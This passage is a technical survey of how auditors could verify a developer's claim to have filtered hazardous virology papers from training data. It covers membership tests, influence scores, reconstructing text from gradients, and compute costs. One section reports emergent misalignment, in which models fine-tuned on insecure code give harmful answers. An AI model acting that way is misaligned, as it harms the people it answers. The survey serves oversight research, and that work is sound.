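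Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often misclassify examples similar to a training example as members. They imagine an auditor who presents such a test to a judge, and a developer who discredits it by showing how often it fails on these similar examples. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model memorized, but not which of them the developer used. That may be enough for a biosecurity audit, because if the declaration excludes all papers on a certain experiment, it makes little difference which version of such a paper the developer used.

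A near-copy in the declared corpus is a bigger problem, because then the developer may have hidden nothing. A permitted review article might state the same finding as the candidate in similar words. The review's influence score should explain part of the fall in loss, so the auditor should check that part of the fall remains unexplained before accusing anyone over the candidate. The auditor should also search the declared corpus for the candidate's text. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of released training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched documents they planned to add to a training run. They replaced 156 documents that overlapped, and acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

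Even a corpus with no copies of the candidate document can contain texts about it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. News reports, reviews and citing papers similarly mention a controversial virology paper.

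### Comparison texts and false positives

To treat a score as evidence, the auditor needs to know how high it would be if the developer had not used the document. The usual approach is to score a set of comparison texts that the model cannot have seen, and find the candidate's place among them. With n comparison texts:

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (n + 1)

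If the candidate scores higher than all 199 comparison texts, the p-value is 0.5%. The auditor should set a threshold in advance, such as 1%. The threshold is the test's false-positive rate, the share of unused documents that it would wrongly flag. The calculation assumes that an unused candidate would be equally likely to have any rank, which is only reasonable if the comparison texts cover the same subject in the same form as the candidate.

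Small differences between members and non-members can ruin the test. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a simple word-counting classifier, with no access to the language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5% by detecting the age of the articles.

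File formats can have the same effect. In one comparison, Banaei and colleagues used text extracted from LaTeX source files for the added papers and from PDFs for the others. Scores from a model that had trained on neither set separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the chance that a random added paper scores higher than a random one of the others, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team put both sets in the same format, the AUC fell to just below 0.5. Form probably affects influence scores too, since gradients can match on answer format alone.

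Cleaning only one of the sets also creates differences between them. An auditor who removes comparison texts that overlap with the declared corpus should apply the same rule to the candidates. Wang and colleagues cite a case where one-sided cleaning let a word-counting classifier reach an AUC of up to 0.86. They recommend training such "blind" classifiers on the text alone as a check. If a blind classifier can separate the candidates from the comparison texts, the auditor needs a better comparison set.

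Finding unseen virology papers is hard. Papers published after training ended cannot have been used, but they discuss newer results. The auditor could instead compare papers from the month before the training cutoff with papers from the month after. But Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the candidate papers from the month before could be in the training data.

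An auditor could also take unseen texts from the declared corpus. At any checkpoint, the model hasn't yet been trained on the later documents, and if the developer shuffled the data, these resemble the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark this way, and their blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on data from the Pile, a public training corpus. An auditor could use such a split to measure how well a membership test works on the audited model. It would supply few comparison texts for a hazardous virology paper, though, because the developer's filter should have removed most papers like it.

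### Whether any comparison set is good enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership tests cannot prove that a large commercial model trained on a given document, even with a careful comparison set. In their view, the false-positive rate should measure how often the test would flag a model trained by the developer's procedure without that document. A comparison set cannot measure this, because the model stays the same and only the document changes.

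In their extreme example, half of all training runs without a certain document would still produce a model with a low loss on it, while every other unseen text always has a high loss. The comparison set would show no false positives, yet half of those runs would lead to a false accusation against the developer. Measuring the true rate of false positives would require training many models without the document. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of its data and couldn't afford the training.

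The problem disappears if someone chose the document at random from a known set before the developer collected any data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site add a random nine-digit number to each article. Such a planted string is called a canary. If an article's number was not in the training data and did not influence anything in it, the chance that the number ranks among the model's top k out of N possible numbers is at most k/N. They also accept as evidence random watermarks in the text, and cases where the model reproduces a long passage that it was very unlikely to produce by chance.

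These methods will rarely help with hazardous biology. A canary or watermark must be in a paper before the developer collects it, and models seldom reproduce documents that appeared only once in training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the training documents that their test identified most confidently for a model with 140 million weights. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

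The argument is convincing when the auditor is an outsider who can only query the model. Zhang and colleagues consider membership tests sound, however, when researchers can repeat the training with and without the document. An auditor with checkpoints, training code and the declared corpus can do part of this by retraining a segment several times on the declared data. Each rerun produces a model that did not train on C in that segment. If C's loss is much lower at the developer's checkpoint than in any rerun, the auditor can rule out that C is simply an easy text. But the developer might have trained on a similar text instead.

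### How well membership tests work on language models

Simple tests that use only the finished model barely work on pretraining data. Wang and colleagues tried six published tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

Stronger tests compare the model with reference models trained on other samples of the data. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models to test the limits of this approach. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained on a single pass over the amount of text recommended for their size, about 20 tokens per weight. The largest of these, with about 1 billion weights, had an AUC of 0.553. A model with 140 million weights reached 0.753 when trained on a single pass over a smaller dataset. In another experiment, they trained a 140-million-weight model on the recommended amount of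 text and scored a pool of texts, half of which were in its training data. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 287 were not in the training data. Changing the random seed used in training could also change whether the test classified a particular text as training data, and this was true of many texts.

Banaei and colleagues ran the most controlled test. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, and inserted documents of their own. They first arranged 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how hard the model found them, then flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo, had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions. Their main score for a document was its loss under a reference model minus its loss under the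 altered model. They tried several references on 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never seen before, each inserted once:

| Reference | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss under the altered model only) | 0.519 | – |
| Checkpoint from the start of the stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Separate run on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Run on the original data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

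The second row describes the situation of an auditor who compares the developer's model with an earlier checkpoint. A rerun on the declared data is closer to the third or fourth row, which is a good reason to do one.

Even with the best reference, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, an inserted document's loss fell by 0.0221 more than its partner's, and it fell more in 85% of pairs. But documents varied so much that the two groups overlapped almost completely. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test identified 52% of short forum posts but still only 5.5% of arXiv papers.

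Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. The test detected 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, at the same false-positive rate, although this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. An auditor therefore has a better chance of detecting hazardous papers if the developer repeated them to make sure the model learned them.

ArXiv papers that the team never inserted also had a lower loss in the altered model than in the reference, by 0.0421, because the altered model had trained on thousands of other arXiv papers. That drop is larger than the 0.0232 that came from inserting a paper itself. If a developer secretly trained on several hundred virology papers, virology papers that it never used would probably look suspicious too. The auditor could treat a drop in loss across the whole subject as a sign of undeclared virology data, but not as evidence that the developer trained on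 a particular paper.

A larger collection does not remove this error. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect the use of a whole collection 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate. But when Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with forum posts, none of which had been used in training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

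Those numbers also hold only if the developer used every document in the collection. If it used only a fifth of them, the average effect would be a fifth as large, and the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many pairs, or about 300 with the best reference.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

An auditor who tests 2,000 candidate papers at a false-positive rate of 1% should expect about 20 false accusations even if the developer used none of them. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5%, each paper would need a p-value of at most 0.05/2,000, or 0.0025%. With the formula above, a candidate that scores higher than every comparison text can reach this threshold only if there are at least 39,999 comparison texts.

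The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Banaei and colleagues use, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false accusations among the papers the auditor names. The auditor sorts the m candidates by p, from lowest to highest, and finds the largest k for which:

p of the k-th candidate ≤ k × q ÷ m

The auditor then names the first k candidates. Here q is the share of errors the auditor tolerates. With 2,000 candidates and q at 5%, the auditor could name 20 papers if the twentieth had a p of at most 0.05%. Measuring a p that small requires about 2,000 comparison texts.

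Banaei and colleagues applied this procedure with q at 5%. Even when half of the candidates were members, their main test flagged none of them. A better version, which divides each document's score by an estimate of its noise, flagged on average 54 of the 4,832 members, plus 3 non-members. When members made up 5% or less of the candidates, it flagged essentially none. An auditor who gathers every available virology paper will probably have a pool like this, with few or no members.

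The count must include every candidate the auditor tried, even those that looked innocent and were left out of the final report. It must also include every query wording and scoring method the auditor tried.

### The memorization test

The auditor can check a candidate a second way, without using its influence on the hazardous queries. If the developer trained on C during a segment, C's own loss should fall across that segment by more than the loss on similar unseen texts. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple formula. For a document d and a checkpoint w:

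M(d, w) = average loss on unseen texts at w − loss on d at w

The change across segment i, which runs from checkpoint wᵢ₋₁ to wᵢ, is:

jump = M(d, wᵢ) − M(d, wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose C's loss falls from 2.90 to 2.70 across a segment, while the average loss on unseen virology papers falls from 3.00 to 2.95. M rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so the jump is 0.15. The auditor can then calculate the same jump for each unseen paper and rank C's jump among theirs.

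An auditor with a candidate document has a text to test, unlike the auditor in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Choi and colleagues found that M was highest on average at the checkpoint right after the model trained on a text, and then gradually declined. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

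Banaei and colleagues saw the same rise and decline in OLMo when they compared their altered run with the original at each checkpoint. Before insertion, the average difference between inserted documents and their partners was close to zero. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 training steps, the difference reached 0.0843 at the next checkpoint but fell to about a fifth of that by the end. Intermediate checkpoints can therefore contain evidence that is mostly gone from the final model.

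Timing can help connect membership with influence. If C's loss drops sharply in the same segment as the unexplained loss reduction, and C has a high influence score there, C is a plausible source of the hazardous knowledge. If C's loss drops in segment 4 but the unexplained reduction appears in segment 11, the developer may have used C, but the model probably learned the hazardous knowledge from something else.

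These patterns are averages, and scores for single documents are much noisier. Choi and colleagues found that most of the texts in a GPT-2 segment had a larger jump than the median unseen text, but to pass at a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate needs a larger jump than 99% of the unseen texts. Choi and colleagues also took their unseen texts from the same dataset as the training data. An auditor would need unseen virology papers instead, because hidden virology data could lower the loss on virology papers in general.

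The format of the text also matters. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX text of papers and then tested the PDF text, the effect was only about a third as large, with a wide margin of error. An auditor whose copy of a paper is in a different format from the developer's could easily miss the effect.

### Insecure code in Qwen and Mistral

The experiments above tested membership using the loss on the documents. The closest matched test of influence scores appears to be in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). It uses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws starts to give harmful answers to questions outside programming. As in an audit, the training documents and the behaviour look unrelated.

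Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion, both of which other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model, then scored 6,000 insecure-code training examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well each example's gradient matched those of the answers. Like TracIn, their method compares gradients without correcting for curvature, but it uses only one checkpoint and the last four blocks of the network.

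They repeated the test on the original models, before anyone had fine-tuned them on the insecure code:

| Model | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Half of the fine-tuned Qwen model's advantage over guessing was present before fine-tuning, so membership in the fine-tuning data cannot explain that half. A smaller Qwen model, with 14 billion weights and no insecure-code fine-tuning, reached 0.590, almost as high as the fine-tuned model's 0.604. An auditor who saw only the 0.604 could easily mistake a difference between two kinds of code for evidence of training.

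The Mistral result is much stronger. Before fine-tuning, insecure examples tended to score slightly lower than secure ones, so the later separation must come from the fine-tuning. But even its AUC of 0.865 doesn't guarantee few false accusations. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 22% of the insecure examples in Mistral and 2.5% in Qwen.

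The choice of harmful answers can also reverse the result. When Reddy and colleagues scored the same examples with the fine-tuned Qwen model but used Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. With the Mistral model and Qwen's answers, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.832.

Even the Mistral result does not show whether the insecure examples scored high because the models were trained on them or because of their subject matter, since the fine-tuning data included all of the insecure examples and none of the secure ones. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model responds to insecure code in general, in which case insecure code outside the training data would score just as high. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a model on a random half of the insecure examples and check whether that half scores higher than the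 other.

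## Finding candidate documents without a list

The tests in the previous section all start with a document that the auditor already has. A gradient method computes its score from a document's text, so it can rank only the texts that someone supplies. If an auditor scores ten million papers and the developer used one that isn't among them, some other paper will still rank first, and the ranking won't show that the true source is absent. Adding up the declared documents' scores might show that something is missing, but it wouldn't identify the missing document.

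Working backwards from the model's answer doesn't solve this. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with a text that the model generated and make two altered copies of the model. One copy takes ten training steps that make the text more likely, and the other takes ten steps that make it less likely. They then compute the loss on every training document under both copies:

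reverse score of z = | loss on z in the first copy − loss on z in the second copy |

For small steps, this difference depends on the dot product of the document's and the output's gradients, much as in TracIn, because training on either one changes the loss on the other by about the same amount. The reverse method therefore measures something similar to TracIn at a single checkpoint, without needing a gradient for every document. But taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a document that made the output less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

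Berdoz and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2-style models, one of which they trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts. They applied Chang and colleagues' one-step test to 25 generated texts, training on the ten top-ranked passages together. The text's probability changed by an average of 78% for the reverse method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. With only the top passage, BM25 produced a larger change (159%) than the reverse method (134%). They also retrained a model of literary texts without the reverse method's top-ranked passages. This raised the loss more than removing the other methods' choices did, but they tried it on only four generated texts. An auditor could apply the reverse method to the answer to a hazardous query, but would still need each document's text to compute its loss.

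### Four places to look

An auditor has four main sources of candidate documents, and each has its own gaps.

| Source | Why search it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the developer's filter removed | They cover the hazardous subject, and some may have gone back into training | Anything that reached training without passing through the filter |
| Public web crawls | They probably overlap with much of the developer's own data | Paywalled papers, deleted pages and private files |
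| Specialist literature | It contains the detailed facts that hazardous queries test | Informal sources, unpublished protocols and subjects the auditor didn't think of |
| Text drawn from the model | It may reflect private or synthetic documents | Knowledge the model rarely produces unprompted, and usually the original wording |

The removed documents are the best place to start, because the simplest way a filtering claim can be false is if some of them stayed in the training data or were added back. But a developer that hid a paper from the declared corpus could also leave it off the list of removed documents. If the developer hands over the filter and the unfiltered collection, the auditor can run the filter again and compare the result with the developer's list. This still wouldn't reveal a dataset that the developer bought later and added directly.

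Web crawls and specialist literature complement each other. A crawl is broad but contains few papers on any one virus. A collection of virology journals is small enough to search closely, but it leaves out forum posts and laboratory manuals. The auditor can use the hazardous queries to decide which literature to collect.

Private and synthetic documents are the largest gap in this search. A developer might train on a contractor's unpublished reports, or on a textbook that another model wrote for training, and no public collection would contain either. The search would probably return public papers on the same subject instead. One of them might fit the unexplained loss reduction well, but that wouldn't show that the developer trained on it. To find the real source, the auditor would probably need purchase records, or the prompts the developer used to generate training text.

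### Drawing text from the model

The model itself may give some clues about private or synthetic documents. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compare a model before and after fine-tuning and generate text that exaggerates the difference. At each token, they combine the probabilities from the two models:

new score = (1 + β) × log p(later model) − β × log p(earlier model)

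With the default β of 1, the score corresponds to the later probability squared, divided by the earlier one. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of the word "capsid" from 0.005 to 0.05, while "the" stayed at 0.3. "Capsid" gets 0.05²/0.005, or 0.5, and "the" gets 0.3, so the less common word now ranks first. A second rule excludes words to which the later model assigns a very low probability, which keeps the text from becoming nonsense.

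The prompts are vague, such as "The", "In" or nothing, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject. Brzozowski and colleagues tried the method on 20 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, each trained on synthetic documents that stated invented facts about one of five subjects. For 16 of the models, a summary of 50 generated texts recovered at least two specific details, such as names or numbers.

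The same texts also repeatedly featured an expert the researchers hadn't planted, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, on subjects including cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. An auditor who found a character like this in a model's output would have reason to suspect that it was trained on undeclared synthetic documents, even if the auditor couldn't obtain them.

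A simpler method, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), produces a list of words. It runs both models on ordinary web text, records the tokens that the later model favours most strongly relative to the earlier one at each position, and counts how often each token appears among them. For a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents about cakes and computer code, grouping these tokens gave one set about baking, one about code, and one of capitalised word fragments that matched the documents' headings. In another test, on models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. If the list were full of terms from one branch of virology, an auditor would know which papers to collect.

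Pretraining would be much harder than these tests, which used fine-tuning data on one or two subjects. Kocher and colleagues also diluted the signal by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and the method still worked better than an earlier one. But they added at most two parts of ordinary text to one part of fine-tuning data, and a few hundred hidden papers in a pretraining segment would be much more diluted. If the auditor has already rerun the segment on the declared data, comparing the rerun with the developer's checkpoint might help, because most of the effect of the declared documents would cancel out.

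Auditors should use text drawn from the model mainly as a search query. If they scored the text itself for influence, it might rank highly only because it resembles the model's answer to the hazardous query. The text may also mix facts from several documents or contain errors that none of them had.

### Choosing public texts with SELECT

Instead of generating text, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public collection for texts that could have caused the change between two checkpoints. Their method, SELECT, works as follows:

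1. Subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. The result is a vector that points from one checkpoint to the other.
2. For each public text, compute the gradient for the model's last layer and compress it to 4,096 numbers. If the model is a classifier, use the label that the fine-tuned model gives the text.
3. Measure how well a training step on the text would point along the vector from step 1.
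4. Choose the best text, then repeatedly add whichever text makes the combined step of all the chosen texts match the vector best.

The researchers assume that the developer released no intermediate checkpoints, so they average the match over artificial checkpoints, which they create on the straight line between the two real ones. An auditor with real intermediate checkpoints could use those instead.

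The last step matters because the best individual matches are often near-copies of each other. Suppose the weights moved in the direction (1, 1). Texts P and Q would each move them by (2, 1), and R by (1, 3). P and Q each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the real change, and R has 0.89. Choosing the top two individually gives P and Q, whose sum still has a similarity of 0.95. Choosing P and then the text that best complements it gives P and R, whose sum, (3, 4), has a similarity of 0.99.

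Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, used SELECT to choose 1,000 texts from a different collection, and trained new models on those texts. They compared the new models with some trained on 1,000 randomly chosen texts and others trained on the true data. For web text, they measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Test | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
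|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (sorting news into 4 topics), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (sorting articles into 14 types), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (judging film reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, Llama model with 3 billion weights, perplexity | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Choosing the texts with the best individual matches gave only 48% on AG News, worse than choosing at random, which supports the step-by-step selection. Gradients were not always necessary, though. On a smaller 1-billion-weight Llama model, SELECT reached a perplexity of 2.61, and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63.

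### Substitutes and sources

SELECT found texts that were useful for training, but by one measure they were only slightly closer to the real training data than random texts were. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the chosen and real texts by comparing their meanings. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT's choices. In a separate check, they gradually replaced chosen texts with real ones, and the distance fell to 0.685.

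An auditor can't tell from a good result whether the collection contains the training data. When Morris and colleagues let SELECT choose from AG News itself, the new model's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 79.2% when SELECT chose from Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the training data. For DBPedia, the figures were 60.3% and 59.4%. The choice of collection still matters, since film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes gave only 36.3% on AG News.

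The researchers also mixed the true fine-tuning data into the collection, where it made up from about 10% to 90% of the texts. As this share rose, accuracy improved and the selected texts became more similar to the true ones. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence that someone might find the real data if it is in a public collection. But a random selection would also contain more true examples as their share rose, so the trend alone doesn't show how well SELECT finds them. Even 10% is far more than an auditor could expect when looking for a few hundred papers among millions.

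The small scale of training is another reason for caution. Fine-tuning made three passes over 10,000 examples of at most 64 tokens each, so it used fewer than 2 million tokens. A single segment in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had about 490 million. Nobody appears to have tested SELECT on pretraining, where the change between two checkpoints comes mostly from documents the developer declared. The difference between a rerun and the developer's checkpoint might be a better target vector there.

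### Estimating the mix of subjects

An auditor who can't find particular documents might still be able to estimate how much of the training data came from each subject. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The auditor provides a small sample of texts from each subject. Like SELECT, WARP creates artificial checkpoints between the two models and measures how well a training step on each text would point towards the final weights. It then averages the results for each subject.

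Two methods can convert these averages into proportions. The simpler one applies a fixed formula that gives higher shares to domains with better matches. The more accurate one trains a small neural network, which requires fine-tuning many extra models on known mixtures to provide training examples.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, on 5,000 examples at a time from four text datasets. They treated each dataset's classes, such as news topics or review ratings, as domains, which gave three to ten domains per dataset. They scored each estimate by its mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the estimated and true share of each domain. If the true shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the estimates are 50%, 20%, 30% and 0%, the error is 0.1.

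The best version had an error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.154 for guessing that all domains have equal shares. Real checkpoints from the fine-tuning runs did not improve on the artificial ones, with errors of 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2 Small. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisier than a straight line. The result is a little discouraging for an auditor whose main advantage is access to real checkpoints.

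An estimate of each domain's share of the training data could, in principle, show that a declaration is false. If a developer says it used no virology papers in a segment and the auditor can reliably show that they made up 5% of the data, the auditor doesn't need to name a single paper. The estimate would also help the auditor decide which literature to search. But it wouldn't show which documents taught the model the hazardous knowledge. Filters are also usually meant to separate hazardous biology from permitted biology, and an estimate by domain may not distinguish the two.

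WARP is also much too imprecise to detect small amounts of hidden data. Three hundred papers of 10,000 tokens each would make up about 0.6% of a 490-million-token segment, and WARP's average error on GPT-2 Small was about 17 times that share. The auditor must also identify every domain in advance, because the estimated shares always add up to 100%. If nobody provides samples of virology papers, WARP will divide their share among the other domains.

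### Reconstructing text from a weight change

The most ambitious approach is to reconstruct the missing text from the model's weights. Much of the research concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each organisation sends a gradient or a change in weights to a central server, and researchers have tested whether the server can reconstruct the private texts from it.

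Reconstruction is easier for images than for text, because a computer can start from random pixels and adjust them gradually until their gradient matches the observed one. Words can't be adjusted this way, since a model's vocabulary has nothing halfway between "virus" and "bacterium". Some methods can recover data from a change in weights alone, but their assumptions don't suit language models. For example, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) assumes that the model minimises squared error and that every input is a vector of the same length.

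For text, the most successful attacks exploit the structure of the gradient. A transformer, the usual design for language models, represents each token as a vector. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for certain weight matrices, every direction in the gradient is a combination of the vectors for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, these combinations fill only part of the space of possible vectors, and an attacker can check which tokens in the vocabulary lie in that part. If the batch has more tokens, the combinations can fill the whole space, in which case every token passes the check.

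Pretraining batches far exceed this limit. The vectors in the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 entries, and each training step in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used 640 times that many tokens. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for small layers added to a model for fine-tuning. The number of tokens researchers could recover was always slightly below the number of neurons in the narrow part of the added layer.

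A segment also combines the effects of many steps. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) explains that with plain gradient descent, an attacker can divide the total change by the number of steps to estimate a typical gradient. This doesn't work with Adam, and different training histories can produce the same final change. An auditor who has only the two checkpoints may therefore find several equally good reconstructions.

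*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) has the best recent result on combined gradients. Its method shortlists likely tokens from the gradient, builds fluent candidate sentences from them, and chooses a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. The last step resembles SELECT, except that the candidates come from the gradient instead of a public collection.

Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the original, SOMP scored 89 with four reviews in the batch, 74 with eight and 76 with sixteen. An earlier method, DAGER, scored 58, 39 and 32. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. After GPT-2 had trained on a set of short reviews ten times, SOMP's reconstructions still shared about 95% of their words with the originals.

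These results are impressive, but the amounts of text were small. Li and Li cut each text to 512 tokens, so even a batch of 128 had at most 65,536 tokens, less than a seventh of one training step in the GPT-2 run. Noise also made the results worse. When they added random noise to the gradient of a single short review, the word overlap fell from 78% at the lowest noise level to 10% at the highest.

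An auditor would have the best chance of recovering undeclared text with a checkpoint from every step and arithmetic that can be repeated exactly, as in Donaghy and colleagues' system. The auditor could then compute the declared documents' contribution to a step's gradient and subtract it, leaving only the gradient of the undeclared text. If that text were short enough, the methods above might recover it without any candidates. With ordinary checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the auditor can't isolate a single step's gradient.

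## Computing and storage costs

Before running a gradient method, an auditor can estimate how much computation it will take. Calculating a document's gradient at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as training on the document once, so the total depends mainly on how much text the auditor scores and at how many checkpoints.

### The price of one pass over the corpus

When a language model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. These two operations per weight make up the forward pass, which gives the loss. The backward pass, which gives the gradient, costs about twice as much because the computer has to work out how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of every layer. In total:

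operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Chang and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion weights, and its corpus had 160 billion tokens. Computing a gradient for every document at one checkpoint therefore takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. One GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 220 days.

Training made two passes over the corpus and took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. Scoring the corpus at a single checkpoint, as TrackStar does, takes half as many operations as training. The TracIn formula with ten checkpoints takes five times as many as training. If the auditor scores each document only for the segments of training that used it, the total falls to about the same number as training.

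The work is easy to divide because one document's gradient doesn't depend on another's. Quirke and colleagues point out that separate groups of GPUs can each score part of a dataset without communicating. A thousand GPUs could finish the pass above in about five hours, but the total number of operations would stay the same.

Queries add very little computation. A thousand questions with 200-token answers come to 200,000 answer tokens, about a millionth of the corpus. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, scored 1,024 text sequences with a model of 410 million weights. With compressed gradients, this took 41 seconds for one query and 40 seconds for 16. An auditor therefore has little reason to limit the number of harmless comparison questions or alternative wordings, as long as they are ready before scoring starts.

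The same team measured how fast four H200 GPUs could score 512-token sequences with a plain gradient dot product. The GPUs scored 49.9 sequences per second for a model with 14 billion weights and 6.9 for one with 110 billion. The larger model has about 7.5 times as many weights and ran about 7.2 times slower, close to what the rule predicts. At the smaller model's speed, scoring 160 billion tokens at one checkpoint would take about 73 days.

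Scoring can take slightly less computation than training. Training needs the gradient of each weight, which is calculated by multiplying the inputs to each layer by the gradients of its outputs. An attribution program can use those inputs and output gradients directly. Skipping the last multiplication reduces the theoretical number of operations from six to four. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that the standard method took only 7% to 19% longer than the one that skipped this step.

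Correcting for curvature with EK-FAC takes longer than using a plain dot product. In the test with 410 million weights, EK-FAC took 58 seconds with compressed gradients, and the dot product took 41. With full gradients, they took 223 and 45 seconds.

Published running times are hard to compare unless the hardware is the same. Yu and colleagues recorded a median of 24.1 hours for jobs that scored 5,000 documents with a version of TracIn, and 8.1 hours for SOURCE. But most of the large SOURCE jobs had run on newer GPUs, and on identical hardware the two methods took the same time per document.

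### Storing gradients or scoring on the fly

An auditor who computes all these gradients must decide whether to store them. At four bytes per number, one full gradient of an 8-billion-weight model takes up 32 gigabytes. Storing one for each of the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' corpus would take nearly 12 million terabytes.

Random projection makes storage possible. Chang and colleagues kept 65,536 numbers per passage, which reduces each gradient to about 262 kilobytes. They report that the complete index occupied 87 terabytes. This matches the arithmetic at four bytes per number, if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes:

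365 million × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 87 terabytes

The index for one checkpoint is still over a hundred times larger than the text it describes, and ten checkpoints would need 870 terabytes. TrackStar's results for the 8-billion-weight model were still improving as the researchers kept more numbers per passage, but they stopped at 65,536 because of memory limits.

Projection still requires the 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, because the computer must run the model forwards and backwards to produce the gradients before it can compress them. It saves computation on later queries, which need only a search through the index. Reading the index's 87 terabytes at 10 gigabytes per second takes less than three hours.

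The alternative is to compute each document's gradient, compare it with the queries' gradients, save the scores and discard the document's gradient. For 1,000 queries, the scores for all 365 million passages would occupy about 1.5 terabytes. If the auditor averages the queries' gradients first, the scores would occupy about 1.5 gigabytes. The auditor can also use full gradients, which avoids compression errors. But a new query requires another pass over the corpus.

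An auditor with a fixed set of questions, agreed with the developer in advance, can score on the fly. If early results are likely to suggest new questions, an index will justify the resources it uses the first time it saves the auditor a second pass.

A developer could collect the gradients during training, when it has to compute them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that their tool for collecting them adds 17% to the running time. The auditor would then have gradients from the exact steps that used each document, instead of from a checkpoint saved thousands of documents earlier or later. However, the developer would have to plan for this before training, and a dishonest one could leave out the gradients of undeclared documents.

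Checkpoints are small by comparison. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model, including Adam's running averages, takes about 96 gigabytes, so 20 of them fit in 2 terabytes.

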